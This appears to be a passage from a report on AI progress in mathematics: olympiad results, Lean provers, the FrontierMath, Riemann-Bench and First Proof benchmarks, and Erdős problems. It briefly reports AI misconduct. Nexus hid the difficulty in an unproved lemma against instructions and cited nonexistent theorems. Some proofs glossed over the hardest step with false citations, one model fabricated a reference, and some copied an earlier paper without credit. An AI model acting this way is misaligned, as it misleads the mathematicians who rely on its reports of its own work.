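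AlphaProof Nexus depends much less on AlphaProof than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model. Gemini writes a draft in Lean, reads the error messages and revises, and it can also use AlphaProof to prove small pieces. After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried simpler systems on the nine Erdős problems Nexus had solved. Gemini with Lean but without AlphaProof solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. AlphaProof alone, using only its tree search, solved none.

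This comparison is slightly biased against AlphaProof, because a system based on Gemini, a general model, had already solved all nine problems. AlphaProof did have some success beyond the olympiad, solving 50 of 100 problems sampled from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research questions in Lean, although all 100 already had known solutions. Still, it solved none of the nine open problems, even though it had beaten nearly every contestant on the hardest olympiad problem of 2024. Olympiad skill of AlphaProof's kind evidently doesn't automatically produce results when applied to research.

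General models have since made the specialised training look less necessary. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, put DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that anyone can download, into a simple loop with Lean. It matched AlphaProof's 50 out of 100 at an estimated cost of less than 30 cents per problem. The same loop with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 and proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in Lean. These systems still rely on Lean, but mainly to correct a proof in progress, whereas AlphaProof also needed it to learn how to prove things.

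Nexus's failures show where this approach was still weak in May 2026. When it couldn't solve a problem, it often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that slightly reworded the original question, even when Tsoukalas and colleagues told it not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it described as well known. Lean accepted none of these attempts as finished proofs. Nexus did best in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable pieces. Most Erdős problems remained out of its reach, and problems that need extensive new theory were even further beyond it.

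## The gold-level results of 2025, in natural language and in Lean

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver, general language models did better without Lean. A model from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI each solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's olympiad and failed on problem 6. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Both models worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the four and a half hours students get for each exam paper.

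### The two natural-language results

Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the IMO's coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the criteria they use for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The IMO vouched only for the answers, not for the system or how Google DeepMind ran it.

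OpenAI ran its test outside the official process. It hired three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on every score. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's statement that the model had no tools and no internet access. Outsiders could not verify those conditions, but they could check the proofs, which the company published. The proofs are hard to read, and Alex Wei, who led the work, calls their style "a little atrocious" in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. His team considered having ChatGPT rewrite them but posted the originals.

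Both companies used parallel reasoning. Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. OpenAI ran several agents at the same time, though Noam Brown, another member of the team, would not go into detail about how. OpenAI's model also thought for hours, whereas o1, the company's 2024 reasoning model, had thought for seconds.

The training is probably the most important part and the least public. Reinforcement learning had mostly relied on problems with short answers, such as the AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But an olympiad proof runs to several pages and can take an expert hours to grade. OpenAI's researchers say they found general-purpose techniques for training on tasks that are hard to check, and that early progress on such tasks persuaded them to try for gold. A core team of three spent about two months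 on the final effort, using the work of many colleagues.

Google DeepMind prepared its model more specifically for the contest. It trained Deep Think on additional theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. Students prepare in much the same way, so this wasn't unfair, but it makes the result a less pure test of general reasoning.

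Few mathematicians could use either model at first. Google DeepMind planned to give a version of Deep Think to trusted testers, including some mathematicians, before selling it more widely. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

### Seed-Prover and Aristotle

Two other companies, ByteDance and Harmonic, used systems that wrote their proofs in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, entered Seed-Prover at the IMO's invitation and had to submit its proofs by July 18, two days after the second exam. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that the system had proved problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 by then and finished problem 1 after the deadline. Four solutions were enough only for silver. The five proofs reported in the paper's abstract would have been enough for gold if ByteDance had finished them all in time.

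AlphaProof built its proofs one tactic at a time. Seed-Prover writes an entire Lean proof, then uses Lean's error messages to revise it. It also states and proves lemmas, small intermediate results, before attempting the main theorem. Lemmas from a failed attempt can still be useful, and the system can combine lemmas from different attempts.

For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as "this function never takes the same value twice", and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has several thousand proved facts. It then ranks them and uses a few hundred of the best in the final proof. ByteDance found that the facts hardest to prove were often the crucial ones. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this method, while problem 5 needed only one that uses less compute and works on the details of a single proof. A separate program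 solved problem 2, the geometry problem, in two seconds once people had written it in the program's language.

Harmonic, an AI company that specialises in mathematics, solved problems 1 to 5 with a system called Aristotle and announced the result on July 28. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a loop that moves between ordinary language and Lean:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
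2. It breaks the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them when Lean returns errors.
4. A search like AlphaProof's, guided by a model with more than 200 billion parameters, tries to prove each lemma and then the theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the language model sees which lemmas succeeded, keeps those and proposes new ones.

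Aristotle also retrained itself on its own attempts while it worked, much as AlphaProof had practised on variants.

Problem 4, about an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers, shows what Lean contributed. One of Aristotle's informal proofs included the claim that the sequence becomes strictly decreasing, and that this is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant. The mistake was confusing a sequence that always falls with one that never rises, which a reader could easily miss. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the logic while translating the argument into Lean.

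### How the two routes compare

| | Gemini Deep Think | OpenAI's model | Seed-Prover | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 5 | 5 | 4 by the deadline, 5 in the end | 5 |
| Time | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper | Up to about 3 days, longer for problem 1 | At most 13 days |
| Form of the problems | Official text | Official text | Experts' formal translation | Experts' formal translation |
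| Who or what checked the proofs | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists | Lean, and a geometry program | Lean, and a geometry program |
| Kind of system | General model with extra training in mathematics | General experimental model | Specialised prover | Specialised prover |

The time given for Aristotle is an upper limit because it runs from the first paper to Harmonic's announcement. The natural-language models were still clearly faster than Seed-Prover, and they needed less help. For both Lean systems, people had to write the problem statements in formal language, though no one had to translate the many lemmas. When a problem asked for an unknown value, both systems used a language model to suggest candidates, as AlphaProof had.

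Clock time is also a poor measure of effort when a company can run many copies of a model at once. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point just after the contest. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work together on each problem, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws if they find none. Students who would otherwise miss bronze might then reliably win gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on AI results whose developers had not disclosed their methods beforehand.

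Lean's advantage is certainty. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. This mattered little at the olympiad, where the graders already had solutions and the proofs were a few pages long, but it matters much more for a long proof of a new result. OpenAI chose ordinary language because, in Wei's view, far more of the world's problems can be approached by informal reasoning than can be written in formal code, so a method that works on informal proofs should be more widely useful.

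The systems that wrote proofs in Lean also used some natural language. Aristotle planned its proofs in ordinary language, and Seed-Prover's training included informal hints and proofs. Their successors have tended to mix the two more. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) is an agent that sends Lean one lemma at a time, because its developers thought that checking every tactic interrupted the model too often and checking only whole proofs gave it too little feedback.

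### How hard the five problems were

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals provided little evidence about progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and problem 6 at 50. An olympiad normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one, which was extremely hard. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

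Problem 3, the hardest of the five, shows what such a rating means. It concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than cn. An obvious first move is to set both a and b to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n), and since it also divides f(n)^f(n), it must divide nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next gives more information, and continuing this way leads to the answer, c = 4. The models' proofs followed this path with small variations.

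Problem 1 was the easiest for people but surprisingly awkward for machines. A triangular array of points has n points along each side, and n lines must together pass through every point. The question is how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the triangle's sides. When n is at least 4, one line has to run along a side. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so it is enough to study n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, but the Google DeepMind and OpenAI models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. Aristotle also used algebra, and Problem 1 was the one Seed-Prover finished late.

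Epoch AI also points out that AI systems could already solve problems of this difficulty. In 2024 AlphaProof solved one rated 40. In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5 when given four attempts by MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament.

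*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) uses a method in which a model drafts a proof, looks for errors and revises it. Epoch AI notes that a UCLA professor claimed to have got all five solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro this way with no extra training, but that nobody had independently verified the claim at the time. If the claim is right, a public model already had much of the gold-level ability, and better use of test-time compute was enough to bring it out.

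Epoch AI argues convincingly that the 2025 score doesn't show that the models could solve the hardest olympiad problems, or even that they had caught up with AlphaProof's best solution. But the score does show a gain in reliability, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Each model produced five proofs without a logical gap, with one submission per problem and no proof checker. This reliability matters for research because a single gap can ruin a long argument.

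### What problem 6 required

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed, without overlaps, on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

On a 4 by 4 grid, five tiles are enough, as the arrangement on the right below shows. The natural first idea, which is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the rest of each row with one strip on either side, takes six. Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square.

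```
. A A A        A . B B
B . C C        A C C .
D D . E        . C C D
F F F .        E E . D
```

On the full grid, the diagonal method takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum, 2,112, comes from a larger version of the pattern on the right. Finding that pattern is difficult, and proving that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles is harder. Unlike problem 3, this problem gives no condition to plug numbers into, so a solver has to invent most of the argument.

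According to Epoch AI, no language model found even the right number. OpenAI used a lot of computation on the problem, and its model finally returned "No answer". Brown regards this as progress of a kind, because mathematicians had complained to him that earlier models gave convincing but wrong arguments when they couldn't answer a question. Wei says hard combinatorics problems tend to need a leap of insight, whereas the models were better at problems that divide into many small steps.

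### What forecasters had expected

In a November 2021 exchange, two well-known writers on AI risk disagreed about how likely an AI was to win olympiad gold by the 2025 contest. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, put the chance at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They based the terms of their forecasts on the IMO Grand Challenge, which *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) credits to a group of scientists around Lean. The system had to exist before the contest and work under its time controls. The challenge also required the system to be open-source, but Yudkowsky objected to that condition, and his forecast covered only technical ability.

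The stake was "one bit of epistemic credit". Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post setting out the terms, records that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano had said beforehand that he didn't think either of them had studied the question carefully, so one bit may be too much.

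Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in any of those years. This seems not to have happened, so his doubts about the problems that need the most invention held up better than his doubts about the medal. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

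He had also written that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. He expected to change his mind less if the winning system couldn't solve the hardest problems.

Forecasts made shortly before the contest were also too low for language models. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave a 60% chance that at least one of them would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two models then solved problem 3, though it was unusually easy for a problem 3. Epoch AI also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but Google DeepMind's result came from Gemini. Even an OpenAI researcher told Brown, about two months before the contest, that he would gladly take two-to-one odds against the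 team.

The gold-level results did not make everyone more optimistic about research mathematics. Wei said soon afterwards that the Millennium Prize problems were "still very far away". Willison quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he added that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome. Tomašev and colleagues record that AI systems solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

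### Full marks in 2026

At the next olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, AI systems solved all six problems. Huawei reported full marks for its system Celia, and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) reported the same for its model dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention.

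By then the ability was no longer confined to one or two leading laboratories. According to Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, the Xiaohongshu model was the lightest in its family, and the company planned to make it open-source. In a private test without the IMO's graders, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points.

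The 2026 score is better evidence of ability than the 2025 one. The gold threshold fell from 35 to 29, which suggests that students found the paper harder, and this time the models solved the hardest problems. The 2026 score also makes it less clear how to date the interval, which ended in about May 2026, two months before any AI had full marks at an olympiad. Because the contest is annual, nobody knows when between the two contests models became able to solve problems as hard as the 2025 problem 6. If research depends on that ability, the real delay was shorter than ten months, and part of the interval was the time models took to get better at mathematics.

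## How a research problem differs from an olympiad problem

Research problems are usually harder than olympiad problems in several ways, which don't always occur together. A system may write long arguments well but know too little earlier work, or it may know the earlier work but fail when nobody can tell it whether a statement is true.

The olympiad problem is problem 3 of 2025, the search for the smallest constant c that limits how fast certain functions can grow.

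The graduate exercise, a standard one in topology, is to prove that at any moment some point on the Earth's surface has no horizontal wind, assuming that wind varies continuously over the surface. If the wind blew everywhere, every point could travel in the direction of its wind, along a great circle, to the opposite point. Topologists assign a whole number, the degree, to every continuous map from a sphere to itself, and the degree can't change during a continuous motion. It is 1 for the map that leaves every point in place and −1 for the map that sends every point to its opposite, so the motion is impossible. The proof takes only these few lines for a student who knows about degrees, but a student who doesn't would have to invent part of topology to find it.

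The open problem is about Hadamard matrices, square grids of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Here is one with four rows:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

Mathematicians expect a Hadamard matrix to exist for every size that is a multiple of 4, but for years the smallest size without a known example was 668. In August 2026, Epoch AI recorded that an Anthropic researcher had reported a solution, crediting three people and the company's model Claude.

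| | Olympiad problem | Graduate exercise | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, the proposers had to submit one | Yes, in many textbooks | Nobody knew |
| Is the statement true? | The solver has to find c first | Yes, the exercise says so | Probably, but nobody had proved it |
| How long is the argument? | A page or two | A few lines | Nobody could say in advance |
| How much earlier work does it need? | School mathematics | Part of a graduate course | Possibly decades of research papers |
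| Who chose the question? | A jury of team leaders | A textbook author | Mathematicians who kept returning to it |
| Who wants the answer? | Hardly anyone after the contest | Many people, but they already have it | Specialists |

The Hadamard problem is as easy to state as many olympiad problems, and a computer can check a solution almost instantly, but the problem was hard because nobody knew where to search for one.

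Mathematicians' accounts of their own work show how much each difference can matter. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collects ten research problems with statements from the people who solved them. One problem was whether certain complicated shapes can always shrink continuously to a point. The researchers proved a weaker property in about an hour, then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger one that turned out to be false. They found a counterexample as soon as they looked for one.

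Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of an old question about paper Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by giving a strip a half-twist and joining its ends. Schwartz had answered the old question by proving that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. It had been open for almost 50 years and took him about four years, off and on, although the proof needs little beyond undergraduate mathematics. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. For this problem, knowing a similar proof from the literature mattered much more than knowing advanced theory.

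*From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), therefore treats benchmark scores and research claims as different achievements, not as levels on one scale. Several tests now fall between olympiads and open research, and each changes some of these features while keeping others fixed.

### FrontierMath's exact answers

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, in November 2024. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that leading models solved less than 2% of the problems, which typically take experts hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added in 2025, contains research-level problems.

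A model can reason at length and run Python code, but it has to submit one exact answer, which a program marks right or wrong, and nobody reads its argument. According to He, who helped to write Tier 4, answers had to be numbers of at least 20 digits or so, which rules out lucky guesses. One public problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of about 70 digits. Its statement combines so much specialised number theory that most mathematicians in other fields couldn't understand it.

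Accounts of the scores often confuse the tiers, so most of the figures below come from Epoch AI itself. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the scores for mid-2025 and Gemini 3 Pro, *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro's, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5's. OpenAI reported the last figure for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
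| November 2024 | Leading models | Under 2% | Not yet written |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| June 2026, corrected version | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

Part of the jump in 2026 came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. If the errors in all 19 caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 62% on the old version. Even then, GPT-5 Pro's score of 13% would mean it solved only about 20% of the sound problems, so most of the rise to 88% must be real. In November 2025, Epoch AI had also increased the limit on model output tenfold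 because models kept reaching it.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. This is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain Anthropic's score of 88%, because Anthropic had no such access.

These dates also help to explain the interval. In July 2025, the month of the gold-level olympiad results, Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, though technical faults affected eight of its attempts. The gold-level models weren't public and might have done better. Even so, GPT-5 Pro solved only six that autumn, and a second run also solved six, though not all the same ones. By June 2026 the best public model could solve seven out of eight. Models had become much better at using advanced mathematics, which olympiads don't test.

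Some of that gain came from models becoming more reliable. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that by October 2025 models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, far more than any one model could solve in a single run.

### Riemann-Bench

The data company Surge AI built a smaller test with the same kind of answer. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 private problems written by mathematics professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates. The problems came from the contributors' own research and had often taken them weeks. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included.

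In April 2026 every model scored below 10%, averaged over 100 attempts at each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 2%. All of them could search for information and run code. The same generation of models could reach gold level on olympiad problems.

One sample problem is to count the structures of a certain algebraic type that satisfy three conditions. An expert expected it to take 40 to 50 hours. A model misread the conditions as part of an unrelated theory, made up a theorem with a fictitious reference, and calculated 2²⁹⁹, far from the correct answer. Olympiad problems offer fewer chances for this kind of mistake because they rely on a short list of standard techniques.

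Garre and colleagues concluded that research mathematics was still largely beyond AI. That was fair given those scores, but the models predated those that did so well on FrontierMath in June. Even that spring, the result depended on how people used the models. Garre and colleagues mention that a Google system built to work through many steps had already reached 48% on Tier 4.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, requires proofs, unlike FrontierMath and Riemann-Bench. Its problems are mostly lemmas and propositions that came up in the contributors' research. The contributors have proved them but haven't published the proofs, so a model can't look them up.

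*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten such questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could try them, and nobody formally graded the attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used human judgment to choose the best of several attempts for some problems, so its results don't give a reliable success rate.

The second batch, in June 2026, had much stricter rules. The human proofs could be at most eight pages long. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the organisers dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results. The public models solved none of the remaining ten. The organisers then ran four AI systems on these problems for up to 24 hours each, with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that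 call a public model many times and combine its work.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three read each solution, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if a referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

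For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random processes, one system found a new argument that impressed the referees. The human proof had taken three researchers with different expertise four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth, although he had probably needed only about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. The time people need to solve a problem is evidently a poor predictor of how hard it is for a machine.

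The systems did best when a published proof was close to what they needed. Three of them solved Schwartz's problem, all by adapting his earlier paper. Some even copied its terminology and labels without crediting it for the argument, which would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

By October 2026 the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, whose problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, a harness called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Both teams had solved two fewer in June. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Together, the five systems solved every problem, but the only one built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, made major errors in every solution.

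First Proof is closer to research than FrontierMath because a system has to convince experts and sometimes work out whether a statement is true. But every First Proof problem has a solution that fits in a few pages, a guarantee that people working on an open problem don't have.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI removed that guarantee in FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began as a pilot in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians had seriously tried to solve each problem on the list and failed. A program checks each proposed solution, so the solution to most problems is a specific object or algorithm, as in the Hadamard problem. Many important questions don't fit this format.

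Three mathematicians on an editorial board helped to grade the problems by importance. By autumn 2026, as He reports, people and AI systems had solved 10 of the 49:

| Grade | What it means | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, with attempts by two or more teams | 6 of 22 |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with it as typical work | 2 of 18 |
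| Major advance | Most people in a broad area would take note | 1 of 6 |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know about it | 1 of 3 |

AI alone solved five of the ten problems, and people working with AI solved the other five. The joint solutions included the major advance, which was a counterexample in the theory of committee elections, and the breakthrough, which concerned ways of proving that numbers are irrational. The problems AI solved alone were all in the two lower grades.

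These numbers are too small to show how success varies with importance. The total may understate what AI can do, because Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could check. If so, the ten solutions are 23% to 34% of the solvable problems. But the count includes solutions from anyone, so it isn't the success rate of any one system.

The grades are also matters of judgment. The first problem that AI solved, in March 2026, was about hypergraphs, a generalisation of networks. Epoch AI had graded it moderately interesting, but removed it from the list in July after deciding it was not notable enough. Credit can be just as hard to decide. A co-author of a solution about the Mathieu group M23, a famous symmetry group, said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited that solution to people, then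 in September introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

FrontierMath Erdős measures how often models solve problems from a fixed set of open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the set as 68 problems that Thomas Bloom selected for their difficulty and interest. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a full proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The other four models solved none, including Claude Fable 5, which had scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

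That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Bloom chose from problems that were still open after many people had tried AI on his list, so the easier ones had already been solved. Writing a proof in Lean can also be a huge task in itself. For one earlier AI result, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Mathlib lacked a theorem that the paper could simply cite. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

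The status of these problems also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's mass release that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a claimed success rate for that release of 9%, or 372 of about 4,000 problems.

### What exact answers leave out

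Tier 4 contains only problems whose authors already knew the answer and could express it as a number, so the scores don't support his conclusion that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Success rates on open problems have been far lower, even for models with nearly perfect Tier 4 scores.

| Test | Solution known in advance | What a system must produce | Does the answer matter? |
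|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | Yes | A proof | Hardly |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Yes | An exact answer | Seldom |
| Riemann-Bench | Yes | An exact answer | Sometimes, to its author |
| First Proof | Yes | A proof that referees accept | Usually, as part of a larger project |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | No | An object that passes a program's check | Yes, to varying degrees |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | A proof or disproof in Lean | Yes |

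An argument with a gap can still reach the correct answer. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI solutions explained the routine steps in great detail and then rushed through the hardest one, sometimes calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain it. If the unproved claim happens to be true, an argument like this would earn full marks on FrontierMath, which grades only the final answer.

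The solver of an exact-answer problem also knows that someone has already found a method that ends in one definite number, so an approach that can't produce one is probably wrong. With an open problem, a failed approach may mean that the idea was bad, that it needed another month, or that the statement is false.

None of these tests measures whether AI can choose a good question. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. Yang-Hui He and others half-jokingly proposed the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI system must produce, without human steering, a precise conjecture that is interesting and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He wrote in November 2026 that no major conjecture had yet passed. One of the closest was a pattern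 in elliptic curves that looks like a flock of starlings when plotted. Number theorists are still studying it, but it fails the test because he and his colleagues steered the search.

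## Research results credited to AI in 2025

AI systems contributed to published mathematics in 2025, but in such different ways that a count of results means little. For example, finding the answer to an open problem in a forgotten paper is useful, but it doesn't require the system to prove anything.

### Degrees of credit

The cases are easier to compare on a scale that records how much of the mathematics came from the AI.

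| Degree of credit | What the AI supplies | What people still do | Cases from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A published answer that others had missed | Confirm that the old paper answers the question | Ten Erdős problems |
| Construction | An object that scores well on a test | Choose the problem and write the test | Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices |
| Step | A lemma or idea | Build the rest of the proof | A theorem about quantum computers, Erdős problem 848 |
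| Guided proof | Much of the argument, over many exchanges | Steer, throw out errors and assemble the proof | Nesterov's method |
| Full proof | The whole argument, from the statement alone | Pose the problem and check the proof | An inequality about trees |

A result can rank high on this scale without being new or important. As Jiang and colleagues point out, even a proof that Lean accepts may repeat known mathematics, so a research claim also needs a literature search and a record of what people contributed.

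How much credit an AI deserves for a result is also a different question from how independently it worked. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of AI use, from none to agents that run experiments for days. But a chatbot can produce a full proof from one question, and an agent can work for days and find nothing.

In Timothy Gowers's experience, language models could already play the role of a knowledgeable supervisor but had not yet earned joint authorship. He explains his standard in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies that OpenAI published in November 2025. When he supervises doctoral students, he asks for joint authorship if he has struggled with the problem and found something that took more than standard expertise, but not if a helpful idea simply comes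 to him more naturally than to the student.

### Open problems with published answers

For the same collection, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to search the internet for solutions to every problem marked "open" on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and significant partial results on ten more.

According to Sawhney and Sellke, the label "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution and failed to find one, so a problem with that label might already have been solved. Problem 339, for example, comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, far too many for most people to read through. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that reasons for longer, found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

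The solution to Problem 1043 was harder to find. The problem concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether this region's projection onto some line must have length 2 or less. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it need not, by finding such a region whose projection onto every line is longer than 2.386. He mentioned this in a brief remark between two theorems, and the published review of his paper did not mention it. Much of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

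These finds saved other mathematicians from working on questions that already had answers. But anyone who heard only that AI had moved ten Erdős problems from "open" to "solved" could easily have thought it had proved ten new theorems. Bloom, Terence Tao and others then began to post unsuccessful AI searches on the site too, as weak evidence that a problem really was open.

The opposite mistake is to take an old proof for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-detecting codes that amounts to a puzzle. Every pair of n points is joined by an edge, and the goal is to choose as few sets of edges as possible so that, for any group of two or more points, at least one set contains an odd number of the edges within the group. For three points, one set containing all three edges is enough, because each pair has one edge and the triangle has three.

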